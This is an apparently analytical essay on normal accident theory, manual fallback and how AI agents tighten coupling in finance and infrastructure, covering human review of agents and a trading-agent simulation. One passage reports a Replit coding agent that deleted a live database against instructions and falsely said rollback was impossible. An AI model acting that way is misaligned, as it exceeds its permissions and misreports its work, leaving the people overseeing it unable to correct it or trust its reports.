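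People who still have the skills to take over by hand may be unable to do so if they lose access to their records. When a reported cyberattack hit a medical practice in Ruston, Louisiana, its doctors could no longer see patients' records or the appointment schedule (DysruptionHub, *Reported cyberattack disrupts care at Green Clinic in Louisiana*, 2026). After a cyberattack on a hospital in Falls City, Nebraska, the hospital switched to paper while it replaced its computers and network. It kept its emergency room open but sent critical patients elsewhere (DysruptionHub, *Cyberattack diverts critical patients from Community Medical Center in Nebraska*, 2026).

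In November 2026, a New Hampshire hospital also diverted ambulances and postponed non-urgent care, according to *Monadnock Community Hospital in New Hampshire diverts ambulances* (Topping, 2026). *Monadnock Community Hospital confirms cyber incident* (McLaughlin, 2026) reports that some planned operations were still off after a week-long outage.

Diverting patients works only if other hospitals are open. In February 2024 attackers spread through software that many Romanian hospitals used for admissions, pharmacy supplies and test results. In *How 100 hospitals switched to pen and paper*, Tidy (2026) recounts that the authorities ordered more than 100 hospitals to disconnect from the internet. That contained the attack, but it left all of them without connected devices or e-mail at the same time. Doctors registered patients in offline spreadsheets and had laboratories send results on paper.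 Some said it helped that Romania had moved to digital systems fairly recently. This fits Bainbridge's concern about later generations, since staff who have never used paper may find the switch much harder.

There are few figures for how much of their normal work people can do by hand. The closest comes from Southwest Airlines, which flew nearly 40 percent of its peak holiday schedule in December 2022 while its overstretched schedulers caught up. That figure overstates what people could do by hand alone, because Southwest's software was still running.

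### How a backlog outlasts the outage

Suppose an automated system handles 10,000 insurance claims an hour and then fails for six hours. Staff can process 500 an hour by hand, so the backlog grows by 9,500 an hour and reaches 57,000. After the repair, the system can handle all the new claims plus 2,000 old ones an hour. Clearing the backlog takes 57,000/2,000, or 28.5 hours, so the six-hour outage causes delays for 34.5 hours. In general:

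time to clear = length of outage × (arrival rate − manual rate) / spare capacity after repair

Extra staff make surprisingly little difference to the total:

| | Claims waiting | Time to clear |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | 57,000 | 28.5 hours |
| Twice as many staff | 54,000 | 27 hours |
| Outage half as long | 28,500 | 14.25 hours |
| Twice the spare capacity after repair | 57,000 | 14.25 hours |

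The staff handle only 3,000 of the 60,000 claims that arrive during the outage, or 5 percent, so their work is valuable mainly if they choose the right ones. If 400 claims an hour are urgent, staff who can handle 500 an hour have enough capacity to deal with all of them on time. But if the automated system normally does the sorting, the staff may have to read thousands of claims to find the urgent ones.

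The true delay could be longer or shorter. Staff have to enter the 3,000 paper claims into the restored system, which adds an hour and a half if each takes as much capacity as an ordinary claim. The queue would also grow if customers submitted the same claim twice, and shrink if some gave up.

### Keeping manual fallback working

Bainbridge's simplest remedy was to let operators control the process by hand for a short time in every shift. Where that is impractical, they need to practise on a simulator. A simulator cannot reproduce faults that nobody has anticipated, so the training should teach general problem-solving as well as responses to particular failures.

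Airlines can apply this on ordinary flights, and Inside Science reports that some encourage pilots to switch off the autopilot occasionally. Others discourage it. Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* blames restrictive airline policies and pilots' fear that flight-data monitoring will flag their mistakes. Casner and colleagues recommend more practice in navigation and fault diagnosis, skills that had declined more than hand control among the pilots they studied.

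For medicine, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, propose scheduled periods of work or simulation with the AI off, and want hospitals to measure performance with and without AI separately. They argue that doctors who hand a task to a reliable tool can usefully turn their attention to other things, and that this becomes unsafe only if the hospital doesn't preserve the skills it needs when the tool fails. In a published reply, the Polish team described its own study as hypothesis-generating and called for rigorous trials.

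Practising without AI on real patients puts them at risk of a missed adenoma. Budzyń and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised the adenoma detection rate by 8.1 percentage points. If that holds in everyday practice, doctors who examine 100 patients with the AI off would find adenomas in about eight fewer patients than they would with it on. Several observational studies have found no such benefit, so the risk may be smaller, and practising on a simulator avoids it.

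The design of the AI tool can also help people stay in practice. In *Designing Against Deskilling*, Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026) had 704 people practise fractions, most of them with an AI assistant. Some received feedback on how much help they were requesting and what that meant for their learning. The feedback roughly halved the odds that they asked for a complete answer, and they did better on a later test without AI. Awarding points for using less help had no detectable effect.

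Drills do not replace lost equipment or records. Breeden asked in the Sintra speech whether regulators should require important financial firms to have completely separate backup systems, or to be able to rebuild their core systems quickly from "bare metal" (blank machines). A separate backup must not share the fault that stopped the main system. FirstEnergy's backup computer was little help in 2003 because it took over the same stalled program. Backups also need realistic tests, as some failed attempts to restart Spain's grid showed in 2025.

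Breeden also asked whether one bank should be able to take over another's basic functions during a disruption, as in the "Power Banking" programme that Ukraine launched in 2022. Deposit insurance already protects customers if their bank fails, but a cyberattack could leave a solvent bank unable to pay them their money.

A stand-in bank could take on only as many payments as its spare capacity allowed. Suppose two banks each process a million payments a day and have capacity for 1.3 million. If one fails, the other can take on 300,000 of its payments, or 30 percent, so the banks would have to agree beforehand which payments come first. The stand-in would also need a recent copy of the failed bank's account records, stored somewhere the failure could not affect. The stand-in's own systems would have to be working too, which is less likely if both banks depend on the same supplier. Breeden urged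 authorities to put more weight on the possibility that several firms will fail at once.

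## What AI agents add to coupling and complexity

People take over when software fails, but they also routinely carry information from one system to another, and the time this takes can act as an unplanned buffer. AI agents are starting to do this work, linking systems that people used to connect by hand. They act faster than people can review their actions, and they respond to what other agents do.

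### Links that people used to make

Suppose a truck breaks down and a dispatcher has to move its load. The dispatcher spends an hour looking up the stock, phoning two carriers and asking the accounts department to pay one of them. If the stock system wrongly lists 4,000 pallets in a warehouse that holds 400, the dispatcher will probably notice before booking trucks for them.

An agent with access to all three systems could finish the job in under a minute. This tightens the coupling, because a wrong stock record would reach the carriers and the bank almost at once. It also adds complexity, because an agent can use different systems in a different order each time, whereas programmers who build a fixed connection between two systems know what passes through it. An agent with access to four systems could connect any of six pairs, and one with access to twelve could connect any of 66. Nobody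 can tell beforehand which pairs will matter, though most never will.

Agents that run on the same model or cloud service can also link firms that have no dealings with each other. The Bank of England and the FCA surveyed UK financial firms in October 2026. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that outside suppliers provided 53 percent of the AI systems that firms rated as highly important, up from 35 percent two years earlier. Three suppliers accounted for 79 percent of the reported cloud and computing relationships. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), only 24 percent of firms said they understood their suppliers' systems in depth, and 81 percent relied mainly on the suppliers' own assurances.

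An AI Consortium working group studied how AI might change the way trouble spreads between financial firms. According to the Bank of England's minutes for June 2026, the group warned that a failure at a shared supplier could spread within minutes. The failure caused by CrowdStrike's faulty file in 2024 spread this quickly without any AI agents.

### Acting faster than people can review

If an agent makes 20 bookings a minute and a reviewer needs 30 seconds to check one, the company would need ten reviewers to approve every booking, which would cancel much of the saving. One reviewer could instead check a random tenth of the bookings while the agent keeps working.

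This works well if a bad update makes every booking wrong, because the reviewer will see an error after an average of ten bookings, or half a minute. If only one booking in 100 is wrong, the reviewer finds the first error after an average of 1,000 bookings, or 50 minutes, and by then the agent has made about ten wrong bookings. The calculation assumes that the reviewer recognises every error, but Citigroup's trader overrode hundreds of warnings.

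Sampling offers little protection against a single irreversible action, which goes through unchecked nine times out of ten. A firm can require approval for irreversible actions alone, but it must first identify them. Breeden judged that a human check on every action is unlikely to be realistic, but this does not rule out selective approval. Members of the AI Consortium also thought human review was impractical in some settings. They discussed "execution boundaries", which separate a language model's reasoning from the actions that follow. For example, the model might propose a payment, while an ordinary program refuses any payment above a fixed amount.

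Speed mainly tightens coupling, and it can do so even when every agent is working properly. In November 2026, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee was concerned that agents could move deposits and investments so quickly that banks and regulators would have less time to respond, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026).

Suppose a bank can raise £2 billion in cash a day, and worried customers want to withdraw £6 billion. If they withdraw it themselves, evenly over five days, the bank can cover the £1.2 billion a day. If their agents withdraw it all on the first day, the bank is £4 billion short. The customers want the same thing in both cases, and no agent has made a mistake.

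### Agents that respond to one another

When agents react to prices and their trades also move prices, they form a feedback loop. Suppose every fall of 1 percent makes agents sell enough to push the price down by a further 0.5 percent. That second fall causes another of 0.25 percent, and so on, until the total reaches 2 percent. In general:

total fall = first fall / (1 − κ)

Here κ, the loop gain, is the ratio of each further fall to the one before it. A gain of 0.8 turns a 1 percent fall into a total fall of 5 percent. At a gain of 1 or more, the formula no longer applies, and the fall continues until something else stops it. The same arithmetic applies to a cascade in which each failure causes an average of b others.

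In the simplest version of this model, the gain κ grows in proportion to the agents' share of the market. If κ is 0.05 when agents manage 2 percent of the money, it is 0.5 when they manage 20 percent. The same selling rule then turns a 1 percent fall into a 2 percent fall instead of a 1.05 percent fall. A firm that tested the same rule when few others used it would have found nothing wrong.

Feedback between agents adds complexity because the result depends on how they behave together, and it adds coupling when each round is quick. Agents don't need to communicate for this feedback to arise. 凤凰网 describes a simulation from the Wharton School in which AI programs that only traded with one another could end up manipulating prices by responding repeatedly to each other's moves.

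Members of the AI Consortium's working group therefore thought supervisors should ask whether anyone can observe, test and contain the behaviour of the whole system, as well as whether each firm can use its agents safely. Testing for contagion might require several firms to test together. Members preferred war games to forecasts, since the aim is to find failures that nobody has predicted. Some also suggested standard reports of AI incidents, so that firms could learn from one another.

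### What agents do in late 2026

Agents are common in UK finance, but few firms let them act freely. Of the 196 firms that answered the October survey, 105 completed the detailed questions about agents. DIGIT gives these figures for the 105:

| How firms use agents | Share of firms |
|---|---|
| To support decisions that people make | 80% |
| To act within rules set in advance | 46% |
| To act, with human approval for certain actions | 22% |
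| To start and complete actions with little human involvement at the time | 2% |

No more than 9 percent of the surveyed firms used agents for trading, starting payments or approving outcomes for customers, or planned to within a year. The firms chose whether to answer and described themselves, so the survey doesn't measure the whole industry. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades, according to 凤凰网, which cites the Financial Times.

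Other surveys seem to show more autonomy. The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit group, found that 62 percent of financial firms had deployed agents by June 2026 and that 93 percent of those gave them autonomy, according to CIO Dive. The difference may be largely because the surveys define autonomy differently. An agent that can issue refunds below £50 has some autonomy, but in the UK survey it would count as acting within set rules. A global survey described in Burges Salmon's *An eye on AI in financial services* found that about 21 percent of firms had taken agents beyond the pilot stage.

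Breeden said in June that shoppers and merchants had mostly used agents for recommendations, with people still making the purchase. Technology and payment companies were working to automate purchases too. Business Quarter reports that some financial institutions have since restricted other companies' agents from entering customers' accounts. It remains unclear who is liable if an agent buys the wrong thing.

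Agents have gone further in software work. Coding agents and general office agents were the most widely used kinds in the UK survey. A coding agent with access to a live system can damage it while doing a routine task. In July 2025 the software entrepreneur Jason Lemkin reported that an agent from Replit, a programming platform, had deleted a live database although he had told it to change nothing. The agent wrote that a rollback was impossible, but Lemkin tried one and it worked. The agent's wrong diagnosis could have persuaded him to give up, so an agent can obstruct correction without resisting it. One case cannot show how often this happens, but it shows why the person in charge needs a way to check a system's condition without asking the agent.

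British officials have become more worried about AI in finance over the past year. In October 2025, Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, told Parliament that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets at that time (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). Two months later, Jessica Rusu, the FCA's chief data officer, said that agents brought new risks mainly because they could do things "at pace" (The Star, *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator*, 2025). By April 2026, the committee expected the risks to grow, "potentially rapidly", and had asked for more work on agents in payments and markets (Bank of England, *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*).

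In November Hall warned that trading agents could collude, make prices more volatile and threaten the supply of willing buyers and sellers, as Jakubowski (2026) reported in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*. The same month, the committee still considered the use of agents in systemically important functions to be limited. These positions are compatible because Hall was describing what agents could do, not what firms currently let them do. *The Mills Review*, from the FCA, predicts that the danger will shift from single firms towards the whole system as AI moves from recommending actions to taking them.

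### A simulation of AI wealth managers

Few AI agents trade autonomously, so most of the evidence about how they might behave together comes from simulations. *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026) models a market in which AI agents manage money for large numbers of clients. The agents trade shares in 20 large US companies. Share prices follow real daily returns from 1990 to 2022, reshuffled in blocks, plus the effect of the agents' trades.

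Each agent assesses the shares, chooses a portfolio, checks its risk every day and trades immediately. Half the agents follow a rule to cut their holdings when prices become volatile, and 30 percent follow a rule to halve their holdings after a loss of more than 15 percent. Clients consult their agents more often after large market moves, which sets off more trading.

Kohli measured how far the agents' own trades pushed the market down over five days. In the worst 1 percent of cases, the fall exceeded 0.62 percent when agents managed 1 percent of the market, 1.41 percent when they managed 5 percent, and 2.16 percent when they managed 15 percent.

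For comparison, Kohli simulated an older kind of automated adviser that gave the same advice but reviewed each client only about once a month, on staggered dates. The agents caused falls 1.47 to 1.90 times as large. Since the advice was the same, the difference came from how quickly and simultaneously the agents acted on it, so it is a fairly direct measure of the effect of tighter coupling.

#### Shared opinions and simultaneous selling

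A common worry is that agents will all think alike because they run on a few models. Kohli calculated how many independent investors the agents' opinions amount to:

effective number = 1 / [(1 − h) × (ρ + (1 − ρ) × H)]

In this formula, h is the share of the variation in opinions that comes from each client's own circumstances. Of the rest, ρ is the share common to all models. H is the chance that two randomly chosen clients use the same provider. Kohli set h at 0.4, ρ at 0.48 and H at 0.66, basing H on figures for chatbot use. With these values the result is about 2, however many million clients there are. Even if every client had a different provider, the result would rise only to about 3.5, because the models would still have much in common.

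It seems to follow that spreading clients across more providers would make crashes milder, but in the simulation it didn't:

| Change to the simulated market | Effect on the worst five-day falls |
|---|---|
| Ten providers of equal size | No clear effect |
| Agents spread each trade over five days | 24% smaller |
| Agents' risk rules differ more from one another | 52% smaller |
| A cap on agents' daily trading once it passes a threshold | 35% smaller |
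| The last three together | 63% smaller |

Trading agents that hold the same opinion usually sell one stock to buy another, so they crowd into the same companies without taking money out of the market. Risk rules, however, make them sell everything at once. These rules protect each client and do harm only because so many agents apply them on the same day.

Having several providers did help when one of them made an error. Kohli gave one provider's agents an unduly pessimistic view for five days. The market fell by up to 1.05 percent if that provider served 80 percent of clients, compared with 0.19 percent if it was one of ten equal providers. If all providers had the same false view, the market fell by about 1.2 percent however the clients were divided. Shared opinions can therefore lower the whole market when they are about the market as a whole and not just about which shares to choose.

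Kohli also replayed past crises with agents managing 10 percent of the market. The agents deepened the 2020 crash by about 8.6 percentage points, on top of a fall of roughly 40 percent. In the slower crisis of 2008, they made the final low slightly shallower because they sold early and began buying again before prices hit bottom. Ordinary volatility barely changed, from 19.5 percent a year without agents to 19.7 percent when they managed 15 percent of the market, so a regulator who watched only that figure could miss the danger.

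#### What the simulations leave open

Kohli's agents follow formulas and are not language models, although their opinions are about as similar to one another as those researchers have measured in real models. The simulation leaves out traders who might buy when the agents sell, or sell ahead of them, and the agents' share of the market is an assumption. The most important limit for studying correction is that the model moves one day at a time, so it can show that a fall gets deeper but not whether people would have had minutes or hours to stop it.

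BIS's *Project Logos* (2026) describes the central banks' simulation that Breeden mentioned, a market in which language models and simpler rule-based programs manage portfolios under the same conditions. The researchers want to find out what makes the models' decisions more or less alike. According to an outline from the BIS, they also plan to test how the models behave under stress and whether outside interventions change that behaviour.

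The BIS announced the project in June 2026 without results, and the Bank was still working on it in November. The project concerns how fund managers divide money between investments, so it may be of little use for understanding agents that trade within seconds or make payments. A simulation also can't include links between real systems that its designers don't know about, and those are the links that cause system accidents.

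### How agents could make correction easier

Agents could also give people more time to respond to failures. Unlike people, software does not get bored watching a quiet display. In Ohio in 2003, an agent that compared the alarm log with the raw data might have detected within minutes that the alarms had stopped working. Breeden suggested that central banks could use agents to combine many kinds of data and look for weak points in a "digital twin", a working computer model of the financial system. Agents can already diagnose some software faults far faster than engineers.

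AI agents might also loosen coupling, because an agent that can query 50 carriers in a minute can find more substitutes than a dispatcher with a telephone. At Southwest in 2022, AI agents that answered thousands of calls at once could have told the schedulers where the crews were while the information was still current. The advantage shrinks when everyone's agents look for the same substitute. If ten shippers each need to move 20 pallets and all their agents try to book the cheapest carrier, which has room for 100, half the pallets have to go elsewhere.

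Designers can also change how fast agents act. When Kohli's agents spread each trade over five days, their clients did about 0.4 percent better a year, partly because slower trading cost them less. Companies may still choose speed, since a client who asks an agent to sell usually expects it to sell immediately. In a real market, an agent that waits may also get a worse price.

Fixing flaws faster can also cause failures. Breeden noted that AI is uncovering many security flaws and that firms have to fix them quickly, before attackers work out the flaw from the published patch. But each patch changes a live system and can break it, as CrowdStrike's security update did. A bank that goes from installing 20 patches a month to 200 has ten times as many chances to break something, unless it also tests them better.

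Using one agent to watch another takes few resources, but the two may miss the same things, as the agents on the telecom benchmark mostly did. Many firms also lack basic monitoring. In the UK survey, 94 percent of firms that completed the detailed questions had a firm-wide AI policy, but only around half reported monitoring their AI systems continuously.

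## Whether accidents in such systems are unavoidable

Perrow claims that complex, tightly coupled systems will have accidents in the long run, not that any particular accident was bound to happen. A system with a 1 percent chance of a serious accident each year has an even chance of one within 69 years and a 95 percent chance within about 300. If better design cuts the yearly chance to 0.01 percent, an accident is still certain if the system runs forever, but the owner will probably retire it first. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) credits this point to Shrivastava and colleagues, who tried to reconcile Perrow with his critics. Much of the dispute is about how far people can reduce the yearly chance.

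### Organisations with few accidents

In 1984 Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin of the University of California, Berkeley, began studying organisations that did dangerous work with few accidents. They looked at nuclear power stations, electricity networks, air traffic control and aircraft carriers. Such organisations became known as high-reliability organisations. The US Navy lost 776 aircraft in 1954 and seven in 2015, according to Flight Safety Australia's *Safety in mind*, though these totals don't allow for changes in how much the Navy flew.

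On an aircraft carrier, at least three people share control of the gear that stops a landing plane, and even the lowest-ranking sailor can call off a landing. Supporters of the approach think such practices solve Perrow's dilemma about who should be in control. The organisation trains everyone in the same goals and habits, so it can trust the people on the spot to make urgent decisions.

Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, reply that calling off a carrier landing is a special case, because the aircraft can go round again and there is usually little other traffic nearby. At busy airports, pilots who broke off a landing have come close to hitting aircraft taking off from a crossing runway. Someone who doesn't know the state of the whole system can safely stop an operation only if stopping it doesn't create another danger.

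Dulac and colleagues also argue that the Berkeley group's examples cannot refute Perrow, because most of them are loosely coupled. Air traffic controllers divide the sky into sectors and limit what passes between them, and a carrier in peacetime can delay or divert its flights. Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987), however, had described carrier flying in *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* as the activity in their research with the greatest tension between safety and efficiency. But a navy can cancel a training flight in bad weather with little consequence, while a power company has to meet the evening's demand. Dulac and colleagues add that carrier landings have a higher accident rate than many other high-risk activities.

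The two camps always agreed in part. Rochlin and colleagues wrote in the abstract of a 1998 version of their article that the idea of "normal" accidents seemed well grounded in experience and theory.

The political scientist Scott Sagan tested both views on US nuclear forces, which had never set off a weapon by accident. He collected near misses that made this record look partly lucky, and argued that backup systems can add complexity and so undermine the safety they are meant to provide. *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024) describes a false alarm in 1979, when US warning computers reported a major Soviet attack. Someone had loaded data from a training tape just as a circuit in a ground station briefly failed.

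Leveson and colleagues observe that the same near misses could show either how close the country came to disaster or how well its defences held. The absence of an accidental detonation doesn't settle the matter, because if the chance of one had been 1 percent a year, the forces would still have had a 55 percent chance of getting through 60 years without one.

### Whether anyone can test the theory

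The sociologist Andrew Hopkins makes a more basic objection in *The limits of normal accident theory*. He argues that the theory covers very few accidents, defines its terms badly and gives policymakers little help. Perrow agreed that system accidents are rare, so he and Hopkins differ mainly on how much the rare ones matter.

Hopkins (2001), in *Was Three Mile Island a ‘Normal Accident’?*, denies that even Perrow's main example fits normal accident theory. Hopkins attributes the accident to management failures and emphasises how organisations communicate information. The engineer's memo that stalled after the Davis-Besse incident supports this view, but it stalled partly because of a technical disagreement that the accident did not settle. Better communication might have prevented the meltdown, but the reactor would still have been hard to understand.

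The vagueness of Perrow's terms can make his theory circular. In a footnote that Leveson and colleagues quote, Perrow admits that he may have judged coupling and complexity partly from a rough idea of how often each kind of system had accidents. If an industry's good safety record counts as evidence that it is loosely coupled, no record could contradict the theory.

Leveson and colleagues would classify systems by their actual design rather than by industry. Perrow's own comparison of how quickly different reactors' steam generators boil dry shows that this can be done for coupling. It is harder to do for complexity, because nobody can count the interactions that designers did not foresee.

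Critics of Perrow's theory point out that commercial aircraft, which he rated as complex and tightly coupled, have very few accidents, while mining, which he rated much lower, has many. This is weaker evidence against the theory than it looks, because Perrow predicted system accidents, which arise from unexpected interactions between failures, and a mine can kill many people through roof falls, a well-known hazard.

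### Designing dangerous interactions out

Perrow thought that safety devices often make complex systems more complex. Leveson and colleagues agree that this can happen with redundancy, which means duplicating parts in case one fails. NASA launched the space shuttle Challenger in cold weather in 1986 partly because each joint in its booster rockets had a second rubber seal, but the first seal's failure led the second to fail. Duplicate parts help against random, independent faults but do little against a flaw in their shared design.

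But engineers have other ways to make a system safer, some of which also make it simpler. They can use a less hazardous material, separate two parts, or add an interlock that physically prevents a dangerous step. They also don't have to predict every accident. Dulac and colleagues note that a ship can carry lifeboats without anyone knowing what might sink it.

NASA's Mars Polar Lander crashed although none of its parts had failed. As it descended, its legs unfolded and produced a brief false signal, which was normal. The software treated the signal as a landing and shut down the engines, as its specification required. The accident therefore falls outside Perrow's scheme, in which every accident starts with a failure. Testing each part separately would not have revealed the danger, but a single rule to discard any signal recorded while the legs were unfolding would have removed it.

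Leveson and colleagues acknowledge that simpler, more loosely coupled designs are often less efficient, and Perrow also said that a redesign would reduce efficiency. If both are right, many system accidents can be avoided by giving up some efficiency, but the people who would have to give it up may not be the ones the accidents would harm.

### Applying the theory to AI

Maas (2018), in *Regulating for ‘normal AI accidents’*, argued that many AI systems are opaque, fast and tightly coupled, and so are bound to have what Perrow called normal accidents. Much of this argument is by analogy, but Maas also gave a reason to doubt that high-reliability methods would transfer to AI. Those methods depend on learning from near misses, and people may not recognize a near miss in an AI system. Anthropic had a similar problem in March 2026, when it could not at first tell complaints about real faults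 from normal variation.

Maas also identified AI systems that should be less prone to such accidents. A biased model that advises on prison sentences can do serious harm, but courts act on its output slowly enough for people to look for errors. The danger is greatest where acting faster than rivals is an advantage, as in trading or war.

Dietterich (2018), in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations*, concluded from the Berkeley research that nobody should deploy AI in a high-risk setting unless the people around it can work as a high-reliability organisation. Police in South Wales used face recognition at 15 public events and found 234 people with outstanding warrants, but they also had 2,451 false alarms, 91 percent of all alarms. A team with time to check each alarm could cope with that, but an officer in a gunfight, wearing a camera that raised the same alarms, could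 not. The same model can therefore be acceptable or dangerous depending on how much time its users have.

Williams and Yampolskiy turned the theory into a scoring scheme. They rate each AI system on four factors that decide whether people can step in:

- how long the AI's output takes to have an effect
- how easily people can see the state of the system
- how often anyone looks
- how easily people can correct a failure

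Williams and Yampolskiy recommend keeping a backup that doesn't use AI when a failure would be hard to correct and the system can't go offline. Designers can apply their scheme before an accident, but its scores are judgments, as Perrow's were. For example, Williams and Yampolskiy put the worst damage from a robot vacuum cleaner at a few hundred dollars. They later added a footnote about a similar robot that had tangled itself in the hair of someone sleeping on the floor, who needed paramedics to get free.

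Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy (2023) judged in *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?* that AI models were complex but not yet tightly coupled, because few systems connected one model to another. They expected that to change, and AI agents have since begun to make such connections. The paper also describes how a single model can remove chances to catch an error. Older translation programs worked in separate steps whose results engineers could check, but a neural network that does the whole translation has no such checkpoints.

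Bianchi and colleagues added two properties to Perrow's list. One is availability, meaning that almost anyone can run an AI model, while few can build a reactor. A single system with a 0.01 percent chance of an accident each year is very safe, but 10,000 copies would together have about one accident a year. The other is incompleteness, meaning that AI models work only up to a certain level of accuracy. A model that is right 95 percent of the time makes mistakes even when it works as expected, unlike a pump, which fails only when it is broken. The small errors that can start an accident are therefore always present.

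None of these four works measures how often AI systems have system accidents. Williams and Yampolskiy reviewed 92 incidents in a public database and found some malicious intent in only eight. They did not sort the other 84 into component failures and unforeseen interactions, as a test of Perrow's theory would require.

### Hazards that people already knew about

Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unsafe at any AUC* (AUC is a common measure of a model's accuracy) that disasters are foreseeable, and that people usually knew about the hazards but did not act, because of commercial pressure, constant rushing or a culture that punished bad news. At Silicon Valley Bank, for example, an internal test showed that rising interest rates could badly damage the bank's bond holdings. The bank responded by changing assumptions in its risk model, and it collapsed about two and a half years later.

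Rushing is especially dangerous because it can weaken several safeguards at once. Suppose a firm runs four checks on each software release. A tenth of releases are rushed, and each check fails on half of those and on 5 percent of the rest, or 9.5 percent of releases overall. If the failures were independent, all four checks would fail together about once in 12,300 releases, but because failures cluster in the rushed releases, this happens about once in 160. An accident that looks like an unlikely coincidence may therefore have a single, fairly ordinary cause that managers could remove.

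Kroll and colleagues also offer evidence from the software industry. Large online services stay reliable despite their complexity partly because managers agree in advance to delay new features once a service has used up its error budget. Managers have a reason to keep this agreement because an outage hurts the company that causes it, but they have less reason when the harm falls on others.

Ding gives a rival explanation for military software accidents, tracing them to how armed forces buy the software. Contractors often write it to a fixed specification, and its users don't try it until changes are expensive. In 1991 an Iraqi missile killed 28 US soldiers at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia after a Patriot air defence system failed to intercept it. The system's timing drifted when it ran for long periods. Specialists knew about the fault and had written a correction, but they gave it low priority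 because they did not expect soldiers to run the computer for so long without restarting it.

This accident differs from the kind Perrow described, even though the Patriot was complex and tightly coupled. Ding asks whether an accident came from an unexpected interaction or from a predictable problem that nobody had fixed. Most of the Patriot's later friendly fire problems in Iraq in 2003 were of the predictable kind. However, Ding accepts that one of those incidents, in which a Patriot shot down a US Navy jet, fits Perrow's theory better, because nearby radars had interfered with each other and created false missile tracks.

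Ding's main cases are all American, and the evidence that early user feedback makes software safer comes from one operation, the 2021 airlift from Kabul. Ding's explanation partly complements Perrow's, since bad procurement can leave a military with a needlessly complex system.

### Three accidents put to the test

Perrow's original test is whether several failures interacted in a way nobody anticipated. Ding's question about known problems adds a second check. This matters because Perrow later reserved the term "normal accident" for cases where everyone had tried very hard to be safe.

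| | Unforeseen interaction | Known safeguard that was missing | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Knight Capital, 2012** | A reused flag switched on abandoned code | A second check of the installation, and a limit that could block orders | System accident, but easily avoidable |
| **North America, 2003** | Minor: two separate monitoring failures overlapped | Trimmed trees and a practical way to shed load | Component failure accident |
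| **Spain and Portugal, 2025** | Remedies for power swings and low frequency raised the voltage | Wind and solar plants that help control voltage | System accident, probably avoidable |

The Knight accident meets the original test because nobody at the firm foresaw that the new code's flag would start the old program. It clearly fails the stricter test, because the SEC had required automatic limits on brokers' orders since 2010, and checking an installation twice doesn't require special insight into how the parts might interact.

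The 2003 blackout is the weakest example for Perrow's argument. Grid operators plan for the loss of one line overloading the next, and this sequence started with trees that FirstEnergy should have cut. It was bad luck, though, that the company's alarms failed while the regional coordinator's software was also down.

The 2025 blackout is the closest of the three to the kind of accident Perrow described. Engineers understood how each remedy on its own could raise the voltage, but Europe had never had a blackout that began this way. Still, Portugal was already using the missing safeguard, and the panel's simulations suggest the blackout was avoidable, though less clearly so than Knight's loss.

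Investigators of any large accident look for missing safeguards and nearly always find some, so hindsight could make all three accidents seem more avoidable than they were. This is less of a concern here because each of these safeguards was already required or in use somewhere before the accident.

So none of the three cases shows that an accident was unavoidable. Perrow could answer, as he did about Three Mile Island, that some other accident would have happened eventually, and three cases chosen because they were large and well documented can't disprove that. Organisations do keep operating without known safeguards. Ten years after Knight's loss, for example, Citigroup's London desk still had no firm limit on the total size of an order. This supports a weaker claim, that accidents are inevitable because of how organisations behave and not because of the technology alone.

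An avoidable accident can still be impossible to correct once it has started. When Spain's power plants began to disconnect in large numbers, operators had only seconds to respond, so any safeguard that could have kept the grid running had to be ready beforehand.

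## Whether correction can fail when no component has goals

Knight's router, FirstEnergy's alarm program and Spain's relays had no aims of their own, and none of them tried to stop anyone from correcting it. People still failed to correct them in time. This suggests an argument about AI:

1. Organisations place AI in tightly coupled systems.
2. Some failures in those systems spread faster than people can correct them.
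3. Nobody can undo some of the resulting losses.
4. Therefore AI can cause serious harm without resisting correction.

The conclusion doesn't quite follow, because the AI in a system may have nothing to do with its failures. A grid that uses a learned model to forecast demand can still collapse because of its relays. The argument is missing the premise that an AI component can start or spread a fast failure. At Knight Capital, ordinary software did this even though staff were free to disconnect it. A learned component with the same access to the exchanges could have sent the same orders, so harm of this kind is possible, though its likelihood depends on how far each premise holds.

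### Testing the premises

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2026) reports that organisations are deploying AI agents rapidly. But few agents work in the fastest parts of coupled systems. The UK survey of October 2026 found few agents in trading or payments, and grid operators use learned models mostly for forecasts.

The Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) wrote in *AI as Normal Technology* that they had seen no rapid adoption of AI for consequential tasks. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the forecasting group AI Futures Project disputes their view that advanced AI will spread slowly. The UK figures support Narayanan and Kapoor so far, so this section's argument is more a warning about the next few years than a description of the present.

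The second premise has better support, most clearly from the collapse of Spain's grid. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that few tasks need superhuman speed. For those that do, such as controlling a nuclear reactor, they say engineers build narrow automatic tools while people keep control of the whole system. The five-second pause in E-mini trading was one such tool, and it probably worked. Spain's automatic load shedding was another, but its designers had prepared for a different failure. Automatic tools therefore offer the least protection in a system accident, which by definition nobody anticipated.

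Even a slow failure can go unnoticed until it is too late to correct. In a 1960 passage that Critch and Krueger (2020) quote in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned of machines whose action is "so fast and irrevocable" that nobody has the information to step in before it is complete. He also described a slower case, in which a bottle factory programmed for maximum output bankrupts its owner, who learns too late that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Wiener concluded that people had better be sure they give such machines the right purpose. That would have helped the factory's owner but not Knight, whose router was supposed to fill customers' orders but failed to keep track of how much it had filled.

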